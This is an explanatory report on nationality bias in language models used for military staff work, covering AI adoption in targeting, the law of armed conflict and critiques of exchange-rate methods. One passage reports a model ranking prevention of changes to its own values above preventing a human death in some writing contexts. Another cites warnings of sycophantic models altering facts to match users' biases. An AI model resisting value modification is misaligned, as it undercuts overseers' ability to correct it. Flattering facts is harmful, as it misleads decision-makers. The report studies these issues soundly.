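# Nationality bias in AI decision support under the laws of armed conflict

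## Language models in military staff work and the rules that protect civilians

At a military headquarters that plans air strikes, staff officers summarize intelligence reports, estimate how an attack would affect people nearby, and write up options for a commander. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary prose, can now draft much of this. An officer might give a model forty overnight reports about a warehouse on the edge of a town and ask for a one-page summary, an estimate of civilian harm by day and by night, and three options with a recommendation, which the commander would read before deciding.

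Nationality bias in this setting means that a model's output changes when only the nationality of the people or states in the prompt changes. This report calls such a change a nationality effect. For example, a summary might describe the same warehouse differently if it stood in another country. In experiments that force a model to choose between groups of lives, some models have favoured one nationality over another. Researchers express the size of this preference as an exchange rate, which is the number of lives of one nationality that equal one life of another in a statistical model fitted to the choices. Making such a choice is very different from summarising forty reports. Whether the preference could also affect summaries depends partly on what the models do in a headquarters. Whether it would matter legally depends on the law of armed conflict, the rules that bind parties during a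 war, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law.

### Decision support and the planning cycle

The model in the example belongs to a decision support system, which is software that informs or recommends military decisions made by a human. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) find no single clean definition in the literature and describe such systems by their functions. The software organises many kinds of data into a shared knowledge base. It uses this base to generate information suited to each user's role, and it lets users build their own displays and reports. It also automates some steps that follow a decision, such as sending a fire order to an artillery unit, and exchanges data with other headquarters and older military systems.

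Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* treats the two as separate concerns, and for decision support the concern is unreliable output combined with people relying on it too heavily. US commanders draw a similar distinction between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Humans remain legally responsible in both cases. The distinction is real, but it is less reassuring when decisions must be made quickly. An officer who approves a ranked list without time to open the reports behind it has legally made the decision, though the order of the list may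 have largely determined it.

The table below shows where text enters the US process for planning air attacks, which takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, in overlapping stages. The stages, timings and products come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The last column is mostly inference from what each product contains, although they propose drafting orders automatically and name language models as a possible aid to assessment.

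| Stage | Hours before execution | What the staff produce | Where a language model could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air Operations Directive | Drafts of guidance based on higher orders |
| Target development and nomination | 60–36 | Prioritised target list | Summaries of intelligence; the written case for each target |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48–18 | Match of weapons and aircraft to targets; master attack plan | Comparison of options, including expected harm |
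| Production of orders | 18–12 | Air Tasking Order and special instructions | Drafts of orders, and versions for partner nations |
| Execution | 24-hour day | Sorties and real-time control | Answers to queries as the situation changes |
| Assessment | During and after | Mission reports and damage assessments | Summaries that feed the next target list |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco present this as a case for building a tool, and they found no existing one that manages the whole cycle. Critics of military AI should take one of their reasons seriously. Staffs have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between commands, and a version error can itself kill civilians or friendly troops.

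The US military already uses the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most detailed public account of its parts. Computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite and drone imagery, and a separate recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a strike. The system also includes language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, analyse documents that users upload, and can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

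Maven has counterparts to the summary and the options in the warehouse example, at least as Palantir's documents and former officials describe it. It has no counterpart to the harm estimate, because none of the uses that CSIS lists is a language model's estimate of civilian casualties. Some of the evidence is thin, including unpublished Palantir papers and a 2023 demonstration of a workflow that was notional at the time.

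### Which armed forces use them

The public record is most complete for the United States, but even there it goes out of date quickly. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract records and found that the aims ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. These deals explain how the models entered military use, but they are a poor guide to which ones the military uses now, because in early 2026 the Pentagon began removing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over usage terms.

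By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, had told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT preferred it to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He named no single replacement, and the stated aim is to run several models at once. This makes a nationality effect harder to assess, because a measurement on one model may not hold for another, and a headquarters may switch models between missions.

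Officials have confirmed broad use of AI on the record but have given little detail about tasks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users. With a companion data platform, it had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, also described GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military staff access to commercial models. It had 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), some of which provided "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". This last use matters because officers receive the rules in a model's wording. The statement does not attribute the choice or rating of any target to a language model. In remarks reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded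 the campaign, credited AI tools with sifting data in seconds but was no more specific. He has also insisted that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Use of the portal varies widely. One official told Vincent that he refuses to see staff about a product they have not run through AI at least once. Another complained that he could not build agents on the portal at all, which seems inconsistent with Stanley's figure of 60,000.

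The reported uses go further than the confirmed ones. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven during the war. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that a senior Pentagon official said the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran. Both accounts are plausible given the contracts. But "used in strikes" could mean anything from translating an intercepted message to ranking targets, and those tasks have very different legal stakes.

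COA-GPT, a US Army research tool that generates and compares courses of action, comes closest to drafting options. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* places it in a large exercise in California in July, so it counts as an experiment.

The evidence is patchier outside the United States. According to CSIS, NATO allies also use Maven. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta are decision support systems, but that does not establish that they contain language models, since a system can use AI to generate targets without one. Two committees of the US House of Representatives found Chinese military purchasing notices. One from July specified the Chinese model DeepSeek for a cyber training range, and one from January sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. These notices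 show what the Chinese military wanted to buy, but Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

Speed and staffing affect how much nationality bias matters. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, roughly one every minute and a half, though planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance. In earlier exercises, about 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in 2003. Former officials said the systems had largely performed as programmed, while the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A careful second reader can catch a skewed sentence in a summary, but a cell of 20 has fewer people available to do that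 check.

### Whose usage terms apply

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on military use of the company's software. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the software available for any lawful use. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The panel split 2–1, and Anthropic has since asked for a rehearing (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

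The Pentagon's formula has prevailed among the remaining suppliers. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. DW counted seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip maker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) added Oracle as an eighth and complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story in Hiru News. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported in February that Google and xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions built into their models.

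OpenAI's contract is the easiest to assess because the company has published part of it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. OpenAI also keeps control of its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". Both OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was, then withdrew the confirmation, so the safest reading is that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusal rates.

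These prohibitions hardly affect the warehouse summary, because none of them covers a model that drafts while an officer decides. The published clauses also contain nothing about treating civilians of different nationalities consistently, so the protection of civilians here depends almost entirely on the word "lawful".

### The rules that bind

The ICRC states that the law of armed conflict applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. Its rules come mainly from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which every state is a party, and from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies much of the law on attacks in international armed conflict.

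The rule of distinction allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the rule, and Article 51(2) forbids making civilians the object of attack. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as something that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. The warehouse qualifies if it stores rockets, but not if it stores flour. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to presume that they are.

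Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol contains no numerical threshold or formula, so the commander must weigh harm against advantage, which are different kinds of things, using the information available before the attack.

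Article 57 adds the precautions in attack. Those who plan must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population unless circumstances do not permit. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the one whose attack should endanger civilians least. These duties fall on planners as well as commanders, which brings the staff officer and her forty reports directly within the law. (Whether the software itself needs the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons is a separate question.)

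Adverse distinction means treating protected people worse on a prohibited ground such as nationality. Several articles ban it, but their lists of grounds differ. Nationality is listed in Article 12 of the First and Second Conventions, on wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces, and in Article 16 of the Third, on prisoners of war. It is also listed in Article 13 of the Fourth, which introduces general protections for the whole population of the countries in conflict. Article 27 of the Fourth, on civilians in the hands of a party, lists race, religion and political opinion "in particular" but not nationality. Common Article 3, the minimum standard for civil wars, also omits nationality, though its list ends with "any other similar criteria". Articles 9 and 75 of the Protocol use the phrase "national or social origin". The ban covers only adverse differences in treatment, so a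 medic may treat the most urgent case first, whatever the patient's nationality.

Most of these provisions protect people whom a party holds, treats or assists, so for a family living beside the warehouse in enemy territory, the stronger argument rests on the rules on attack. Article 50 defines a civilian without reference to nationality, and Article 51(5)(b) covers the loss of "civilian life" without qualification. A staff that discounted some civilians because of their nationality would therefore get the proportionality assessment wrong even if no article on adverse distinction applied.

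More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including China, Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The United States, Israel and Iran, the main belligerents in the war that has drawn the most public attention to AI-supported targeting, are therefore not parties.

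States that have not joined Additional Protocol I are still bound by much of its content as custom, the unwritten law formed by general practice that states accept as legally required. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists distinction between civilians and combatants as Rule 1, proportionality as Rule 14 and precautions from Rule 15 onwards. Its Rule 88 prohibits adverse distinction, including on grounds of national origin, in applying the law of armed conflict generally, so it reaches further than the treaty articles on people in a party's hands. The United States criticised the study's method, but it accepts that distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions bind its forces. In 2011 it also said that, out of a sense of legal obligation, it would follow Article 75 in its treatment of people it detains in international armed conflicts. Israel's Supreme Court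 applied distinction and proportionality as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Some details remain open to argument, such as whether each clause of Article 57 binds a non-party exactly as written.

### How preferences arise that nobody specified

A language model can acquire preferences between nationalities even though no developer programs them in. ("Preference" here means a stable pattern in a model's choices and implies nothing about feelings.) The developer first adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. If reports from one country tend to name the dead and reports from another tend to give only their number, a model that predicts both well has learned the difference. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the probability of a rater preferring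 answer A to answer B is about 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the first model towards answers that score highly. Few of the raters' comparisons are likely to have asked them to weigh lives in one country against lives in another, so the second model scores such answers by extrapolating from what raters liked on other questions, perhaps a sympathetic tone towards poorer countries or a familiar view of world politics. The resulting preference could favour either country and is hard to predict from the developer's intentions.

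The same process can reward agreement with the user. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the Chinese military's newspaper warned in June of models that alter facts to match their users' biases. If an officer's prompt is already biased, the model's draft may repeat that bias. Further training for military customers could change the pattern again, and a model trained to refuse less will answer questions on which a consumer version would have declined to choose. These mechanisms explain how a nationality preference could arise, but not which training stage produced a particular one. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage, and only the suppliers and the military can do this for the versions on classified networks.

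## How researchers infer the value a model places on a life

If an officer asks a chatbot outright whether a Pakistani life is worth more than an American one, it may well answer no. Researchers therefore infer the answer from many small choices the model makes, much as economists estimate what people would pay for a shorter commute from the flats they rent. The result is an exchange rate, such as ten lives from one country for one from another. Such figures have circulated widely since early 2025, usually without the calculation behind them. That calculation can turn a modest preference in a model's choices into a very large ratio.

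### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out the method that later studies have either copied or criticized. They showed a model two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. This is a forced choice, because the model cannot answer that the two are equal. In the nationality experiment, each option described saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness. The lead author later said that this wording avoided refusals.

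A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single answer is weak evidence of its preference. In most of the experiments, the team asked each question ten times, then ten more times with the two options swapped. If a model chose ten Nigerians over ten Japanese in 15 of the 20 answers, the team would record a 75% preference for the Nigerians. Asking about every possible pair would have been too expensive, so their program began with a random selection of pairs and then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value and had few comparisons so far.

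They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that psychologists have used since the 1920s to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the AI model favours that outcome, and lets this utility vary around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Two outcomes with the same average give Φ(0), which is 50%. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Only differences matter here. Adding 5 to every μ would leave each probability unchanged, so a utility of 1.2 means nothing on its own.

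At this stage the rescue of ten Nigerians and the rescue of a hundred are separate outcomes with separate scores. To connect them, the team drew a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The fitted curve gives the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope, a, measures how fast utility rises as the number of lives grows. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. These curves often fitted the scores closely, and the team excluded any group whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05.

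The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves reach the same height. If both countries have the same slope, setting the two utilities equal gives

N₂ / N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

In practice, researchers fit a separate slope for each country, so the ratio depends on how many lives are at stake. With a gap in b of 0.9 and slopes of 0.3 for the favoured country and 0.4 for the other, one favoured life equals about 9.5 others, but a hundred favoured lives equal only about 300 others. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless report one rate per country, which they obtain by combining comparisons in both directions. They explain this step only briefly.

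### A worked example

Suppose two invented countries, Avaria and Belmark, have curves with a slope of 0.3, b is 0.9 higher for Avaria, and σ is 1 for every outcome. The exchange rate is then e^(0.9/0.3), or e³, which is about 20. A journalist could fairly report that the AI values one Avarian as much as 20 Belmarkers.

When the model must choose whether to save one Avarian or one Belmarker, it saves the Avarian with probability Φ(0.9/√2), or about 74%. The next table shows how this probability changes as the number of Belmarkers grows.

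| Belmarkers offered against one Avarian | Chance that the model saves the Avarian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |

The model's choices hardly change when the number of lives rises a hundredfold. Even with a hundred people on the other side, it saves the single Avarian more than a third of the time. The same slope implies, oddly, that the model would choose to save ten Avarians over one Avarian only 69% of the time. The ratio of 20 to 1 therefore combines a moderate lean towards Avaria with a weak response to how many people live or die, but the formula attributes all of it to nationality.

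A flat slope inflates the ratio because the slope, a, is in the denominator of an exponent. If the numbers have little effect on the model's choices, offsetting even a small lean takes a very large number of extra Belmarkers. In the table below, only the slope changes. The lean is constant, so at equal numbers the model picks the Avarian 74% of the time in every case.

| Slope a | Exchange rate | Chance of saving ten Avarians over one |
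|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 403 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 20 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 4.5 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 1.8 | 1.6 to 1 | over 99% |

The bottom row should worry an auditor as much as the top one. When the numbers are equal, the model in that row favours Avarians in three out of four choices, even though its rate of 1.6 to 1 looks nearly fair.

Small errors in the slope matter too. If the true slope is 0.3, an estimate of 0.25 raises the rate from 20 to 37, and an estimate of 0.35 lowers it to 13. A fit counts as bad only when its typical error exceeds about 0.22 in utility. At a slope of 0.3, doubling the number of lives changes utility by roughly that amount.

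In the first version of the paper, a chart of how GPT-4o trades off the wellbeing of named individuals includes a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. If the utility curves for two individuals had the same slope, a rate this large would require a gap in utility about 50 times that slope. The rate most likely comes from extending a nearly flat curve far beyond any quantity in the questions, so it is not a reliable measure of how much wellbeing the model would exchange.

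### What the method found in GPT-4o

The best-known result concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that is now several generations old. Mazeika and colleagues compared the value it placed on lives from 11 countries. From most to least valued, the order was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote that the model valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and described such results as "deeply ingrained biases".

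This order closely follows national wealth, from the poorest country to the richest. Human raters may have rewarded sympathy towards poorer countries during training, or the model may treat a rescue as more remarkable where medical care is scarce. According to the lead author, the team added the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out differences in healthcare, and the utilities changed little.

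Several findings indicate that the ranking is a consistent pattern rather than the product of random answers. Across 23 models, the more capable ones gave answers that fitted a single set of utilities more closely. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. In the bigger open models, simple classifiers could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed the description. The pattern also held when researchers translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels, or placed long stretches of unrelated software text before the question.

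These checks support the overall ranking of outcomes better than they support any ratio between nationalities. The outcomes tested ranged from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so the correlation can stay very high even if neighbouring items, such as rescues in two different countries, swap ranks.

### Newer models

A blogger reran a similar procedure in late 2025 on about ten newer models, and the results differed by developer and even by model size. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but put white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast came out roughly equal across both race and sex. The results closest to nationality concern immigrants to the United States. GPT-5 valued most immigrant groups at two to three times a native-born American, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued one native-born American as much as 4.3 skilled immigrants. So the GPT-4o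 ranking is no guide to the direction of the preference in another model. (All of these ratios also depend on a slope, so a twentieth could reflect a lean no stronger than the one towards Avaria.)

In the rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in the immigration test and "illegal aliens" below every group but one, though the two labels describe the same people. The method therefore measures, at least partly, the tone of a description. This matters more for military use than any of the rerun's ratios, because intelligence reports are full of loaded names for groups, and two agencies may use different ones for the same villagers.

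*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict choices not used in the fitting. For countries, the predictions were right 93% of the time on average, and at least 89% of the time for every model. Models newer than GPT-4o therefore also have consistent preferences among countries, but this accuracy figure measures only consistency, not the rate at which a model would trade one life for another.

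The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries for four recent models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method derives from the 2025 paper, but it uses different questions: which of two countries' growing influence the model would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. Neither question is about people living or dying. The dashboard reports clear differences in which countries the models favour, which is useful evidence about their attitudes to states. A low score does not establish that a model places a low value on that country's civilians, since it could distrust a government and still treat the people under it as equal to anyone else.

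The dashboard's scores also cannot be converted into lives, because its questions contain no quantities from which to estimate a slope and derive an exchange rate. Its programs present each pair of countries to the model once in each order, ask for a brief reason before the choice, and discard refusals. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and convert the result to the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means that the model should choose the higher-scoring country about 64% of the time.

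### How far the result depends on the question

The original prompt has the model choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. A critic who reran the released code argued that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, seemed to treat the options as two pieces of news. Suppose the news is that someone has recovered from malaria. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, that is simply good news. In the United States, it also implies that an American caught malaria, which could signal an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian report without valuing the Nigerian more.

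To test this, the critic reworded the options so that each stated who would survive and who would die. The gaps shrank sharply in both models. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life equalled 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one. The rate between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to about 2. In a similar test on religion, the number of Christian lives that equalled one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4, which the critic thought might be indistinguishable from equality given the noise.

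The lead author replied that the team had meant the options to describe states of the world relative to a baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He argued that stating the deaths describes a different world, so the utilities need not match. He also pointed out that the real prompts mentioned terminal illness, which kills people everywhere, so learning of a case in one country implies little. Later he argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" already made the options exclude each other. The critic answered that this contradicted his earlier reply and didn't explain the drop from 6.2 to 1.7.

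The critic has the stronger case on the size of the gap. If the phrase already made the options mutually exclusive, the two wordings should have given similar rates, but the rates differed by a factor of almost four. If it did not, the famous ratio was not a trade of one group's lives for another's. The paper's claim about direction is better supported, because Nigeria stayed above Japan and Japan above the United States under both wordings.

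Another criticism was that the letters A and B often influenced the answer more than the content did. A revision of *Utility Engineering* (2025) responded with an appendix in which GPT-4o chooses between a sum of money and a car. When the sum was $3,000, the model picked whichever option came first. It took the money in either position when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. *Utility Engineering* concludes that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has no neutral option. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and it improved predictions of choices held back for testing across a wide range of models.

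That is a convincing defence of the averaging, but a model's tendency to favour an option because of its position can still do harm. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models behaved like textbook rational agents about the content of an investment, yet often gave identical portfolios different weights when the researchers swapped their labels or positions. The differences were large enough to change which portfolio ranked higher. Averaging can also hide very different behaviour. A model that saves the Avarian every time she is option A, and 48% of the time when she is option B, has the same average as a model that saves her 74% of the time in either position. A staff officer, unlike a researcher, usually sees a list in only one order, so the effect of position is not averaged out.

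#### A neutral answer

The sharpest challenge came from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times over. When the model rated its preference on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. They concluded that the model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask.

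Defenders of forced choice can reasonably reply that behavioural economists use it routinely, and that an indifferent subject's answers should average out to 50–50. If GPT-4o had no lean, removing the midpoint should have produced no ranking once the researchers averaged over both directions, but it did. Training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer when the subject is obviously the worth of human lives, which hides a weaker tendency that appears when that answer is unavailable. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny such a preference if asked directly.

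Both experiments are informative, and which one is relevant depends on the military task. A staff officer who asks a model whether the residents of two districts matter equally will probably be told that they do. But a model asked to rank evacuation sites must put one first and cannot answer "no preference". Khan and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale and did not calculate exchange rates, so their work casts doubt on the meaning of the GPT-4o ranking but does not provide a corrected ratio.

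Their other experiments suggest the problem extends well beyond this one prompt. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Across five models, these changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries.

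#### Time to reason

In the original experiments, the model had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first. In the discussion of the reworded prompts, the lead author said that in new results, exchange rates moved "much closer to 1" when the model could reason before answering. He compared this to the difference between a snap judgement and a considered one. The revision of *Utility Engineering* does not include those results, so the size of the change remains unclear.

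The claim is plausible because a model's reasoning could reveal that it is about to rank people by nationality. Khan and colleagues found a related effect when models compared job application letters with different cultural tones. Asking for a rationale before the rating shifted the results more than any other format change they tried on those letters.

Some commentators thought the remark about reasoning settled the question, because they expected any system making life-and-death judgements to reason first. Others replied that speed matters in war and medicine, so users there might prefer a faster model. Militaries could choose either kind. Reasoning models are cheap and widely available, but Maven users have already remarked on how fast Grok is, and a staff preparing hundreds of strikes a day has an obvious reason to want quick answers. Anyone who cites an exchange rate should therefore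 state whether the model could reason before it chose.

### How the writing task changes the rate

Giving a model a different task is a bigger change than rewording a question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the task, collecting more than 1.2 million choices from five models: two sizes of Llama, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing, so the results do not depend on immediate answers.

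One half of the study covered 50 outcomes, including a death averted or a year of life added in each of seven world regions, sums of money, the rescue of animals, and events such as nuclear war. The broad order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts, because saving a life ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, in every context. But 61% of outcomes, averaged across the models, changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The earlier robustness checks were weak for the same reason, since many outcomes in a varied list can change rank even when the overall correlation is close to 1.

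Exchange rates varied more than ranks across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest on average over the models, ranging from 1.69 times for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between a human life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9. In the most extreme 5% of pairs, rates shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average. That figure needs caution because Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero and then divide one outcome's utility by another's, so an outcome with a utility close to zero can produce a very large ratio.

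This calculation differs from the one that produced the GPT-4o ratios because it uses no curves, slopes or varying numbers of lives. The figure of 2.47 is therefore not a margin of error for the ratio of ten Americans to one Japanese. The median also covers all pairs of outcomes, such as elephants against computer chips, not just lives in different regions. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that a rate measured in one setting may be substantially different in another.

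The models differed greatly in how consistently they ranked the human-life outcomes across contexts. Between the two contexts that disagreed most, the correlation between these rankings was 0.42 for Qwen and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude kept the human-life outcomes in nearly the same order, but their position relative to other outcomes changed with the context. In the school essay, it ranked preventing one death below preventing a modification of the AI's own values for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

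The other half of the study suggests that even the direction of a model's preference between countries depends on the question. Kerche and colleagues had earlier put 20.3 million comparisons to GPT-4o-mini and found that it favoured rich countries, and GPT-4o gave nearly identical answers. But when choosing whom to save, GPT-4o favoured people from poor countries. These results could both hold if the model has absorbed a flattering picture of wealthy countries and a sympathetic attitude towards people in poor ones. A general ranking of countries, such as the dashboard's, therefore cannot show which country's civilians a model would favour when choosing between lives.

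Trhlik and colleagues asked their five models subjective questions about 15 countries, such as which had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a more interesting culture. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards poorer countries overall. All five models shifted towards poorer countries when the task was to write a video script, and towards richer ones when there was no writing task. Asking the question without a task is therefore also a context that can affect the answer, and most audits have asked it that way. Changing the task significantly altered the larger Llama model's country preferences in 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the output in 5%.

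None of the five contexts was military, and all the prompts were in English. An intelligence summary is as formal as a news article, but it has a different reader and purpose, and it concerns a war that the user's own side is fighting. Results from contexts such as a Reddit post and a school essay can't establish whether a military setting would widen, close or reverse a gap between nationalities.

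### What an exchange rate predicts

An exchange rate is a good predictor of a model's answers to more questions of the same kind, put in the same way, as the high accuracy on held-back choices shows. The critic's rerun showed that it also gives some indication of which group the model will favour when the questions are modestly reworded. It does not show how often the model will favour that group, because Avaria's 74% is compatible with a rate of 400 to 1 or 1.6 to 1. To show how often, researchers would have to publish the slopes and the raw share of choices at equal numbers along with the rate.

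It is more doubtful whether these preferences guide anything beyond the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking extends to answers written as sentences rather than single letters, but the questions were still hypothetical, and a model can easily recognise that. The lead author replied that stated attitudes still deserve attention, because most people would worry about someone who professed to hate another nationality even if that person had not hurt anyone. That is a fair reason to investigate a model further, but it is not evidence of what the model would do with forty intelligence reports.

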